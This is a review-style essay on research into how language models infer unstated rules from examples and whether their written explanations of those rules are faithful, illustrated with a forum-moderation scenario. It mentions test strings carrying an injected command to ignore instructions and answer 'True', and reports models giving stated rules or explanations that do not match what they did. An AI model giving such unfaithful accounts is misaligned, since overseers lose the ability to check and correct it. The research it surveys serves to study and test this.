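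Most people now use models that developers have fine-tuned to follow instructions. In Jerry Wei and colleagues' tests, this training made PaLM better at learning meaningless labels but stopped it from following flipped ones. Its accuracy, measured against the original labels, never fell below chance, whereas the original PaLM's had fallen as low as 31%. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further fine-tuning on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restores the ability to follow flipped labels, even though the training includes none.

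Small models still struggle with flipped labels, at least when they see few examples. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight labelled film reviews. Its accuracy was 92.5% when the labels were correct and 47.4% when they were flipped, so it had stopped following the usual rule without learning the reverse. (The paper's headline "override rate" of exactly zero means little, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible.) Eight examples may be too few. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* reports that a model needs far more examples to follow flipped labels than to adopt a persona. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with little more than a billion weights do learn flipped labels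 on some other tasks.

The names of the labels matter even when they don't mislead. Marinescu, Cho and Oermann (2025), in *On the relationship between the choice of representation and in-context learning*, sorted the same sentences by emotion under many sets of names, from "fear, angry, happy" to "biomedical, malware, cloudy". More examples generally improved accuracy whatever the names were, but the names that did best with no examples generally stayed ahead. The Bayesian account would predict roughly this, with the names supplying part of the prior. The result also suggests that anyone whose standard runs against the ordinary one might do better with arbitrary names, since Kossen and colleagues found that models learn arbitrary labels faster than flipped ones. For example, a forum for practising insults, which removes polite posts, could call its categories A and B instead of "acceptable"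 and "unacceptable".

### AmbiBench

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduces AmbiBench, a benchmark that tests how a model chooses between two rules that fit its examples equally well. Changing the labels on a familiar task doesn't test this, though it does show whether the model uses the labels. Every sentence in AmbiBench has two features that could determine its label. "The hawk is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor place, so the label X could stand for either. "The director is in the museum", labeled Y, doesn't settle which, because it mentions a person and an indoor place. "The hiker is in the meadow" does, because it puts a person outdoors, so a label of X would show that the rule depends on the place.

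In other sentences, the competing features are the mention of a religious leader and the gender of a pronoun, or a proper name and a negation. The prompt opens with an instruction to output X if the sentence contains a "[category withheld]". Twenty sentences follow, and the reader predicts each label before seeing the correct one.

An ideal learner resolves the ambiguity quickly. The first label leaves one candidate rule for each feature, and each later labeled sentence has an even chance of ruling one out, because the benchmark picks the two features independently. After five sentences, the chance that both rules still fit is 1 in 16. Tamkin and colleagues compared models and people with a learner that guesses until only one rule fits and is always right afterwards.

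The best model, text-davinci-002, did significantly better than the 96 people in the comparison, who each worked through one series of twenty sentences online. Both the model and the people fell well short of the ideal learner. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling the model superhuman, because the participants may have been tired or distracted. But it was at least competitive with paid participants on a task that could not be solved from general knowledge.

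People and models also started from different assumptions. In another test, they saw only two labelled sentences, which fitted both rules, and then had to label a third on which the rules disagreed. Most scores were near 50%, as expected when the examples don't show which rule is intended. But when the intended feature was negation, people were right every time, and the models were not. The groups were small, but people apparently find a "not" more noticeable than a name. That tendency would lower their scores when the name was the intended feature.

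Exposure to ambiguity partly explained why some models did better than others. OpenAI's older davinci model did poorly until Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned it on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the six tasks. It then matched text-davinci-002 on the other two. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied did not help.

In an office example from the paper, the prompt gave text-davinci-002 two commands that create online storage for employees. Both employees happened to have Japanese names, and both commands put the files in a data centre in Japan. The model then had to write the command for someone with a different kind of name. It sometimes chose a different location, and did so far more often for white American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Whoever wrote the two examples might not have noticed that they left unclear where other employees' files should go.

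### Learning what "wudsy" means

AmbiBench has only two candidate rules at a time. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) uses a task with many more. The learner must work out which objects are "wudsy", a made-up word. The objects come in three sizes, three colours and three shapes, and appear in sets of one to five. The learner labels each set and sees the correct answers before moving on to the next, for a total of 25 sets and about 75 objects.

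Of the 112 rules, 34 depend only on an object's own features, as in "blue or small, but not both". The other 78 also depend on the rest of the set, as in "the same colour as another object". Steven Piantadosi and colleagues designed the task in 2016 and tested about 22 people on each list of objects, so Loo and colleagues could compare the models' answers with human ones. Loo's team turned the pictures into phrases such as "medium blue rectangle" and gave each model all the earlier correct labels before every new set.

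Scores on the last quarter of the objects, when learners had seen most of the evidence, were as follows.

| Learner | Rules about the object itself | Rules about the rest of the set |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| GPT-2 (14 sets only) | 70.3% | 70.9% |
| Bayesian program | 99.4% | 88.1% |

The Bayesian program, previously the best available model of how people do this task, starts with a library of logical terms and weighs up the rules it can build from them. GPT-4 and Gemma 7B have no such library, yet they equalled or beat people on the simpler rules. The right-hand column is harder to interpret, because GPT-2, a primitive model that was given about half as many objects, came within three points of GPT-4. A learner must be able to get much of the score on these rules without finding the rule.

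Loo and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to state its rule before labelling each set, and the rules it gave help explain the scores. Its labels agreed with its stated rule about 96% of the time for both kinds of rule. But on the simpler kind, its final stated rule was equivalent to the true rule in only 44.1% of cases, compared with 82.4% for the Bayesian program. On the other kind, GPT-4's final stated rule was never equivalent to the true one.

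When GPT-4 got a rule wrong, it had tended to string together descriptions of the objects that had been wudsy so far. For "circle or blue, but not both", it proposed "large green or medium yellow circles", which fitted 71% of the labels it had seen. For "the same colour as another object", it listed large circles, medium triangles and small circles that were not green, which fitted 39%. Sometimes such a guess fits well by luck. When the rule was "the only blue circle in the set", GPT-4 proposed "small blue circle", which fitted 98% of the labels, so someone who looked only at its predictions would have thought it had found the rule.

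Loo and colleagues take the 96% agreement as a sign that the stated rule and the labels have a common source in the model. They may be right, but GPT-4 wrote the rule first, so the agreement could just mean that it can apply a rule it has written. Its score also fell when it had to state a rule, from 98.7% to 93.4% on the simpler kind of rule and from 73.7% to 68.7% on the other. This suggests that it had been labelling some objects in a way its statements did not capture.

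People's accuracy dips when an object contradicts the rule they have been forming, then recovers. To test whether a model's accuracy would dip and recover at the same points, Loo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 7B on people's answers, including their mistakes, and tested it on new lists of objects. Its probabilities accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's answers, more than the Bayesian program did after similar fitting. A version fine-tuned on the correct answers made fewer errors but accounted for only 57.6%.

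This close fit depends on the fine-tuning. Loo and colleagues cite an earlier figure of about 42% for GPT-4 without it. What the fine-tuned model learned carried over to 20 rules that were left out of its training but used the same logical ingredients. It did not carry over to rules about which colour is in the majority or minority, which need an ingredient missing from the training. So a language model can learn to imitate how people find rules of a familiar kind, but there is little sign here that it does so without fine-tuning.

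### Grids and games

GPT-4 and Gemma 7B are old models, and progress since then has been fast. The best-known measure of that progress is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For instance, the rule might fill every closed shape with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old rules doesn't help. The puzzles require only elementary knowledge, such as what counts as an object.

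The designers expect every solver to share that elementary knowledge as a prior, since countless transformations fit a few pairs of grids. The prior doesn't always settle the answer. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) notes that ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test, allows two attempts at each puzzle partly because some are ambiguous.

ARC-AGI-2 is much harder than the original. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). In May 2025, François Chollet and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 solved 3% of the puzzles (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). The winner of that year's competition, which limited the computing power of its 1,455 teams, reached 24% (*The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, 2026). By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs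 the tests (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). Inferring an unstated rule from a few examples is close to a solved problem for short visual puzzles with a definite answer.

The third version replaces the grid pairs with small games that come without instructions. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), players have to explore, plan, remember what they have learned and work out the goal for themselves, and the scoring compares how efficiently people and AI systems use their moves. When the test appeared in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading models scored below 1%.

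Scores on it now depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it remembers between steps. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with an adapted one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard harness, higher than either, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

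The model is the same in both runs, so part of the gap between 70% and 100% may come from how well it retains what it has inferred. The gap therefore doesn't measure how often the model fails to infer a rule. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model chooses notes to carry forward as it plays, recording objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation of its own. The forum moderator's software would similarly have to select what to keep from thousands of past decisions.

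### Finding rules in words

Tests that use words have gone less well for the models. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) adapted the puzzle about number triples so that the hidden rule is a category. If the rule is "animals", a model might first see a bat, a seabird and a tarsier. As before, it tests its own sets of three, and it has twenty turns to name the rule. The researchers always drew the opening items from a category narrower than the rule, in this case vertebrates.

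The opening items are therefore misleading. By the size principle, three vertebrates are better evidence for "vertebrates" than for "animals", so a sensible learner's first guess is too narrow. If it then proposes more vertebrates, such as a dog, a frog and a trout, it will always get a yes. To discover that the category is wider, it has to propose something its guess rules out, such as three insects.

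The best of twelve models, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the rule in 75% of games, and only 27% of its proposals fitted its current guess. Models not trained in extended reasoning found the rule in at most 41% of games, and at least two-thirds of their proposals fitted their current guess. Across all twelve models, the more a model sought confirmation, the less often it succeeded (a rank correlation of −0.78). The link also held across individual games in an analysis that allowed for differences between models, which suggests it doesn't arise only because weaker models are worse at both things. These models are older than the ones that mastered ARC-AGI-2, and newer ones may well do better.

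The moderator's assistant usually has no such opportunity, since it receives twelve decisions and can't propose a thirteenth post.

*Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (November 2026) uses real languages in place of invented rules. Models have to work out a feature of a language's grammar from text. They can often recall the answer if they recognise the language, so the test prevents them from recognising it. The models then fall back on whatever is most common among the world's languages. Experiments with flipped labels showed the same reliance on the prior, which here is sensible but wrong for unusual languages. Models would presumably make the same mistake with a forum that has unusual rules.

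### What a made-up rule leaves out

An invented rule, such as whether two objects are the same colour, has no borderline cases, and its examples are always labelled correctly. The ideal learner in AmbiBench can therefore discard a rule for good after a single mismatch. Doing the same with the moderator's record would be reckless, because one odd removal could be an exception she would defend, a mistake she would regret, or a click on the wrong button.

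Experimenters also choose rules that a model cannot get from general knowledge, so that they can tell what it learned from the examples. But when a model infers a standard that people actually hold, it may have to rely mostly on general knowledge. A model could solve every grid puzzle without understanding what irritates cyclists. A model that fails to swap "positive" and "negative" could still predict the moderator's decisions well, because she uses words the way everyone else does.

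An experimenter could turn the bicycle forum into a test of this kind by declaring that the rule is to remove shop links posted by sellers. The correct label for the longtime member's post would then be "kept". A post in which a member recommends her brother's shop would also be labeled "kept", because she isn't selling anything herself. The real moderator may never have considered a case like the brother's shop. She would have to decide, perhaps after asking how often the member mentions it, and until she did, there would be no correct label to score a model against.

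## Experiments that ask the model to state the rule

If the model wrote down the rule it had inferred, the moderator could check it before any hard case arrived. If she read "remove posts that link to a shop", she would see that the model was going to remove the longtime member's answer, and she could object. She could not have found this problem from a good score on ordinary posts.

The check works only if the statement describes what the model does, a property researchers call faithfulness. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) points out that a rule can be faithful to a model that is itself wrong. Such a rule would still help the moderator, because she would know what to correct. She would be worse off if the model wrote an excellent policy against advertising and she approved it, but the model went on removing links.

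### Instruction induction

*Instruction Induction* (Honovich, Shaham and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark that asks models to state the rule behind a set of examples. The prompt describes a friend who read an instruction and wrote an output for each of five inputs. The model sees the five input-output pairs and has to complete a sentence beginning "The instruction was". The 24 tasks include making a word plural, rewriting a sentence formally, and finding what guitars, pendulums and neutrinos have in common (they all involve oscillation).

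The researchers scored each instruction by giving it to a language model without the examples and measuring how well that model did the task. Instructions written by the largest InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, scored 43.6 on average, compared with 66.4 for instructions written by people. Those written by the original GPT-3 scored 6.5.

Honovich and colleagues chose tasks with simple instructions, so five examples were usually enough to single out the right one. The score measures whether an instruction suits the task, but not whether the model that wrote it does the same thing when it works from the examples alone.

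### ArticulateRules

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) made that comparison in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* with a dataset called ArticulateRules. Each case is a short string, such as "pig dog 4 cat lizard", labelled "True" or "False" according to one of 29 kinds of simple rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". The prompt tells the model that the pattern can be expressed in plain English. In separate tasks, the model labels a new string, chooses the correct rule from two options, and writes the rule in its own words.

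Before judging a model's statement of its rule, the researchers had to establish which rule its labels followed. Ordinary held-out strings can't show this, because a model that looks for the word "dog" and one that looks for any mention of a dog will give the same labels until a string says "canine" instead. The researchers therefore altered strings in fifteen ways, including synonyms, translations ("gato" for "cat"), misspellings, capitals and stray spaces. Some strings also contained a command to ignore the model's instructions and answer "True". If the model's labels still matched the rule about nine times in ten, the researchers treated the rule as a close description of its behaviour.

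Testing can't show that the stated rule is an exact description of what the model is doing. The model might be looking for either "lizard" or "zyrpluk", a made-up word that no test string contains. This is a version of the grue problem, and Sherburn and colleagues set it aside because such a rule seems unlikely.

The table shows three models' results with 64 examples in the prompt. Each model's figures cover only the three rules on which it labelled ordinary strings best, so the rules may differ between models.

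| Model | Labelling ordinary strings | Labelling altered strings | Choosing between two rules | Writing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie | 93.8% | 76.1% | 43.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-3 | 99.0% | 89.8% | 44.8% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93.1% | 100% | 71.9% |

GPT-3 labelled almost as well as GPT-4, but it chose between two rules no better than chance and could rarely write one. Comparing only their labels would have missed most of the difference between the two models.

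The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 to label strings, kept the ten rules for which its labels had become perfect, and fine-tuned it again on altered strings. After this, it scored above 90% on both ordinary and altered strings for all ten rules. But when they asked it to write the rules, it failed in all 200 attempts. Finally, they fine-tuned it on correct statements of nine rules and tested whether it could state the tenth, repeating this for each rule. It still scored zero on seven of the rules, and 5%, 15% and 40% on the other three.

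The fine-tuned model's answers often contained the right word in the wrong rule. When the rule was that the input does not contain "suffix", the model wrote that the input does contain "suffix", along with a word starting with "s". Sherburn and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have added only a simple final step that converts the model's calculations into a label, and that the model would be unable to describe this step. They didn't test this explanation. They also couldn't fine-tune GPT-4, so the failure may be specific to the weaker model they used.

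### Stating without using, and using without stating

GPT-3 could use rules that it couldn't state. *An Incomplete Loop* (Liu, Neubig and Andreas, 2024) looked for this gap and its reverse, rules that a model can state but not use, in GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and two Llama 2 models. In the simplest test, the prompt gave five pairs of numbers produced by a hidden function, such as 20x − 13, and the model had to predict the output for another number. Across three conditions, the model either saw only the examples, also received the true function, or first proposed functions of its own and then applied one.

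GPT-4-turbo predicted the next number correctly 30% of the time when given only the examples, and 96% of the time when given the true function. When it proposed five functions and kept the one that looked best, it chose the correct one so consistently that the researchers had no variation to analyse. So it could usually identify the function, even though it usually got the next number wrong when predicting it directly.

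GPT-3.5-turbo stated the function less reliably, so Liu and colleagues could check whether its correct statements went with correct predictions from the examples. The correlation was 0.0013, so the model's success at predicting was essentially unrelated to its success at stating the function.

Part of this gap probably comes from the arithmetic. A model that predicts the number directly has to find the function and calculate with it in one step, but it can do these separately if it states the function first. The moderator's rule involves no multiplication, so the gap may be smaller for that rule.

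A second test replaced the numbers with invented words for colours. "Lug dax" means "blue green" and "lug bluf" means "blue blue", because "bluf" repeats the word before it. A GPT model's ability to state what a word meant was still only weakly related to its ability to translate phrases containing that word. Oddly, GPT-4-turbo translated better with its own list of meanings, which had some errors, than with the correct list the researchers had written.

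The last test was translation to and from Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text on the web. The two GPT models got only five and four of 18 grammatical features right, and having the models write their own rules mostly didn't improve the translations. Of the three tests, Kalamang is the most like a forum, because nobody designed the language to have a short description. But even a correct word list and a sketch of the grammar didn't help most of the models much, so stating the rules was only part of the difficulty.

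People show the same gap between using a rule and stating it. *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 1977 study in which people learned to recognise strings of letters that followed an invented grammar. Many who were good at it could give no reason for their choices, or gave an irrelevant one. Loo and colleagues report that participants in the original experiment with "wudsy" objects also described rules much less specific than the ones they seemed to be using.

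### What newer models write

Newer models are much better at naming a rule. GPT-5.2-Chat usually found the hidden category in the word games described earlier, but there it could choose its own tests. The moderator has only fixed examples, and the best evidence on that situation comes from *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles that resembles ARC-AGI but is easier. Each puzzle illustrates a simple concept, such as "inside and outside". The models had to write a rule as well as produce a grid.

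The researchers read the rules and sorted them into those that captured the intended concept, those that fitted the examples some other way, and those that didn't fit. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. The colour numbers were an arbitrary code for showing the grids as text. Gemini's rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

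On text versions of the puzzles, o3 produced the right grid 75.6% of the time, and people did so 73% of the time. But about 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people saw coloured pictures and couldn't be misled by the numbers that stood for colours in the text versions. The researchers also couldn't classify about a fifth of the rules people gave for right answers.

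The models' grids matched their stated rules in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined. The strange rules were therefore mostly accurate descriptions of what the models did, and they could show a reader when a right answer had come from the wrong idea. The moderator would want the same from a written policy. If hers were "remove posts that link to a shop", she would know that the model's perfect record on the queue was partly luck.

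When the models saw the puzzles as images, they inferred the intended rule more often than their answer grids suggested. Gemini stated the rule for 23.5% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 5.8%; o3 stated it for 40.0% and produced the right grid for 29.2%. The gap arose partly because the models often misjudged the size of the grid.

The written rules also varied from run to run. The researchers gave each model the same 48 puzzles three times, and its rules fell in the same group all three times for only about 55% of the puzzles. A moderator who asked a model twice to state her policy might get two different policies, and she would have no obvious way to tell which one described last week's removals.

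All three models date from 2025. Newer ones are far better at grid puzzles, so the share of unintended rules has probably changed. But *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tested more recent models on related puzzles and found that even the best still struggled to solve all the test grids of a puzzle. Rules that fit the examples too narrowly would produce this result, though careless mistakes could produce a similar one.

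### A rule or a story told afterwards

A model that states a good rule for its own labels may not have used that rule to produce them. It could have guessed the rule from the labels afterward, just as it could propose a policy against advertising after seeing the moderator's twelve decisions. Sherburn and colleagues concede that, in their best result, GPT-4 might have written the correct rules because they were the most likely continuation of the prompt. They therefore call success on their test necessary but not sufficient for faithful explanation.

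Loo and colleagues favoured the view that GPT-4's labels and stated rules have a common source. *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models*, a preliminary report on the same task, tests this explanation by interfering with a small Llama model. If a single representation produces both the label and the stated rule, altering it should change both. If the model instead makes up the rule after choosing the label, changing the label should be enough to change the rule.

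In the first experiment, the researcher copied internal activations from a run in which the model gave one label into a run in which it gave the other. For the two rules reported, this often changed the label but never the rule the model stated. In another experiment, the researcher let the model label an object, secretly swapped the label, and then asked for the rule. The stated rule changed about 90% of the time.

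The model seems to be justifying the label it appears to have given, but it could also be treating the swapped label as new evidence. A person who saw "not wudsy" beside a blue circle, and trusted it, would revise the rule too. The first experiment is better evidence of two separate processes, but it covers only two rules. The report also found that small models are poor at labelling and stating rules together, so larger ones may work differently.

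Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, without looking inside them. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts what the first will answer about a similar patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. A faithful explanation should improve the prediction. The score is the fraction of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

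score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the second model is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Explanations helped most with predicting diabetes (43%) and least with moral dilemmas (6%). The low score on moral dilemmas is discouraging for anyone who hopes that models will explain the values they act on.

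Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car could carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether models have special knowledge of themselves by replacing each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. Explanations by the top GPT-5 models scored 35.9%, and the replacements scored 31.7%. The difference was in the same direction for every family, so the researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions. They probably do, but the replacements provided nearly nine-tenths of the benefit, so any capable model could guess most of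 what these explanations convey from the question and answer alone.

The models in this experiment were also using their own judgement. They had no labelled examples to infer a rule from, so the scores may not carry over to a forum policy. But the moderator could easily use the same method by giving a colleague the model's written policy, having the colleague predict the model's verdicts on fifty new posts, and checking whether the policy helped.

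In another test, the model must change a case just enough to reverse the label it gave. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines whether such edits reverse the label and whether they alter the parts of the text people consider relevant. On the bicycle forum, if the model's stated rule is to remove advertising, it should be able to make the longtime member a seller and so turn the member's answer into a post it would remove. If the model also removes the original answer, the stated rule was false.

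Some researchers compare a model's explanations with what they can decode from its internal state. *NeuroFaith* (2025) gives an example in which answering a question required an intermediate fact. The model's explanation named the singer Sam Cooke as the link between question and answer, but the decoded states contained Louis Armstrong, the correct link, and not Cooke. The method depends on how well the decoding works, and an intermediate name is much easier to look for than a policy on advertising.

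*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that asking for an explanation can change the decision, which complicates all of these tests. A model can also give different answers to the same question, so a single mismatch between a stated rule and a label proves little.

The moderator can avoid part of this dispute by having the model write the rule first, correcting it herself, and then having the model label every new post by the corrected rule. It would no longer matter whether the rule explained any earlier labels. But she would lose whatever the model had learned from her decisions without putting it into words, and GPT-4's labelling of "wudsy" objects did get somewhat worse when it had to state a rule. She could measure the loss by running both methods on a few hundred old posts and reading the ones where they disagreed.

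## Whether reasoning step by step improves the inference

A model can write out its reasoning about each post before labeling it, instead of writing a policy once. This helps a great deal with mathematical word problems, but the results with hidden rules are mixed, partly because researchers use the word "reasoning" for three different procedures. First, a person can write out the reasoning for each example in the prompt. Second, a model can reason freely before it answers, from examples that contain only cases and labels. Third, software can have a model propose several rules, test each one against the examples and keep those that fit.

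### Reasoning that people write into the examples

In the original form of chain-of-thought prompting, a person writes the intermediate steps for every example. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) calls these examples "reasoning blueprints". A worked problem about apples and prices, for instance, shows the method without giving the answer to the next problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this approach requires someone to write a new prompt for each new kind of task.

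An unwritten standard is different because the model is supposed to infer the reasoning. Suppose the moderator writes "the author sells bicycles, so this is advertising" beside each of her five removals. The model will probably keep the longtime member's post, but only because she has told it the rule. Explaining her removals may be the best thing she could do for her forum, though she can do it only if she knows her own reasons. The model's success after reading them doesn't show that it can infer a standard.

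### Free reasoning about hidden patterns

In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared step-by-step reasoning with immediate answers on nine datasets, each with a definite rule connecting inputs to outputs. The tasks included grid puzzles, lists of numbers and translation into invented languages. Models saw the same examples in both conditions, and the examples included no reasoning. Averaged over 16 models, immediate answers were right about 30% of the time and reasoned answers about 25%. A more elaborate method, in which the model explores several lines of thought, was right about 20% of the time. The gap between immediate and reasoned answers was widest on the grids and other symbolic puzzles, and on two datasets it grew as the researchers added examples. With the largest models, reasoning occasionally did as well as answering immediately.

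Reasoning puts a few hundred tokens between the examples and the answer, and that distance alone seems to lower accuracy. When models recited Shakespeare's sonnets or counted down to one before answering, accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer. Moving the model's own reasoning above the examples improved accuracy substantially, though not to the level of immediate answers. On two datasets, reciting lowered accuracy less than reasoning did, even when the recitation was longer, so something in the reasoning itself must also have misled the models.

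The problem probably lies in the rule the model writes down. When Zheng and colleagues tested finding a rule and applying it separately, models were worse at finding a rule than at applying the correct one. On one of the invented languages, they succeeded at both stages in only 5.3% of cases, yet free reasoning produced the right answer in 16.7%. Many right answers therefore came with a faulty rule or a faulty application of it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a reasoned answer draws on both the written argument and the unwritten pattern recognition behind immediate answers. When reasoning succeeded on the lists of numbers, cases where only the unwritten route worked were 7.5 times as common as cases where only the written one did. Their explanation fits the figures well, although results from models that fail five times in six are weak evidence about models that can do the task.

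### Grammars and exceptions

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose six tasks from the psychology literature on which people do worse when they put their thoughts into words. They tested models on these tasks with and without step-by-step reasoning.

One task used an invented grammar, which works like a map of one-way streets marked with letters. Any route through the map spells a valid string. A model saw 15 valid strings and had to say whether a new one followed the same grammar. Half of the new strings did, and the other half had one letter replaced.

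| Model | Immediate answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before every answer, scored 57.7% on a subset of the problems. GPT-4o, answering immediately, scored 94.0% on the same subset. Guessing would score 50%.

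Liu and colleagues suggest that simple, broad patterns are easy to put into words, while complicated grammars are hard to describe. A model that answers immediately can use all the information in the 15 strings about which letters follow which. A model that reasons in writing has to pick out a pattern it can state, such as "they all start with T", and the patterns that are easy to state may not be the ones that matter.

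In another task, the model sorts ten vehicles into two classes. It is told the right answer after each vehicle and repeats the list until it gets all ten right or has made 15 passes. One feature suggests a tempting rule that works for eight of the vehicles and fails for the other two. Each vehicle also has a unique licence plate, so the model can instead memorize which plate goes with which class. GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes on average when it answered immediately and 12.5 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, it got stuck at about eight out of ten, the score it would get by following the rule and never learning the exceptions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed 2.3 passes without reasoning and 6.4 with it.

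Remembering individual cases would help the moderator's assistant less, because forum posts don't repeat as the vehicles do. But a forum can easily have a rule with an arbitrary exception, such as no shop links except to the charity that fixes up old bikes. A model that reasons from the general rule may keep removing the charity's links even when the prompt includes several that were approved.

A prompt that told the models to match licence plates removed the deficit, so they could evidently reason through the task once they knew which feature to use. The result also shows how easily a reasoning prompt can give away the answer. If a researcher tries ten such prompts and reports the best one, the score partly reflects her own knowledge of the rule.

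### Games with secret rules

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave models short records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games and asked them to state the rules. Some rules were ordinary, and others were secret inventions, such as a chess piece that moves in a straight line and then one square diagonally, or a dice roll with a prime total that beats every other roll. Most models got over 90% of the ordinary rules right. On one secret chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55–65% of the time, while the models trained to reason were right less than 25% of the time.

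This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because it includes no model both with and without reasoning. Three of the four reasoning models were small, including 32-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, and they were compared with large models such as DeepSeek-V3. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because OpenAI's o3 is not a small model and it also did badly. Another weakness is that GPT-4o judged whether each stated rule was correct, including its own.

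Annotators sorted the failures in the reasoning models' transcripts and found that between 40% and 61%, depending on the model and game, came from doing arithmetic where none belonged, such as treating card suits as numbers. In other failures, the models made up rules that nothing in the record supported, or generalised from too few moves.

Jin and colleagues describe how such mistakes build up with a simple equation:

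error after a step = (1 − γα) × error before it − γ × noise

Here α, between −1 and 1, measures how relevant the step is to the real rule, and γ measures how far the model shifts its belief in response. If γα is 0.5, a step halves the error, apart from noise. If the model is pursuing an irrelevant idea and γα is −0.1, each step increases the error by 10%. A model that starts by adding up card suits will therefore get further from the real rule the longer it reasons.

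They also present a proof that the expected error first falls and then rises as reasoning gets longer, so there is a best length. But the equation gives this result only if something changes along the way, such as later steps being worse than earlier ones. If steps are equally relevant and equally noisy throughout, the expected squared error either moves steadily towards a fixed level or grows from the start. Real transcripts may well include such a change. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer.

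Theorists have since studied the question in models that infer a straight-line relationship from examples. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, distinguish errors that accumulate over a long chain from errors that each further step amplifies. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) finds that a model's training determines how many steps are best, and that the examples limit what any number of steps can achieve. The moderator's twelve decisions surely impose the same kind of limit.

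Jin and colleagues improved their reasoning models with a template (list the relevant objects, propose rules, check them), worked examples that avoided arithmetic, and a limit on length. Together, these changes raised accuracy on several secret chess and dice rules by 20–40%, and the reasoning models then beat the non-reasoning models in most games. Some of the gain may come from human knowledge, because the people who wrote the worked examples knew which kind of mistake the models should avoid. But checking the proposed rules requires no such knowledge, and other researchers have built methods around it.

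### Proposing rules and testing them

In *Hypothesis Search*, Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 propose 64 rules in plain English for each of 100 ARC grid puzzles and condense them to eight. GPT-4 then turned each rule into several short computer programs. The researchers ran every program on the puzzle's examples and had GPT-4 revise the ones that failed, up to three times. They then used a program that reproduced all the examples to generate the answer for the test grid.

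| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 17% |
| State a rule, then answer | 19% |
| Write and test programs, with no stated rule | 23% |
| State rules, then write and test programs | 30% |
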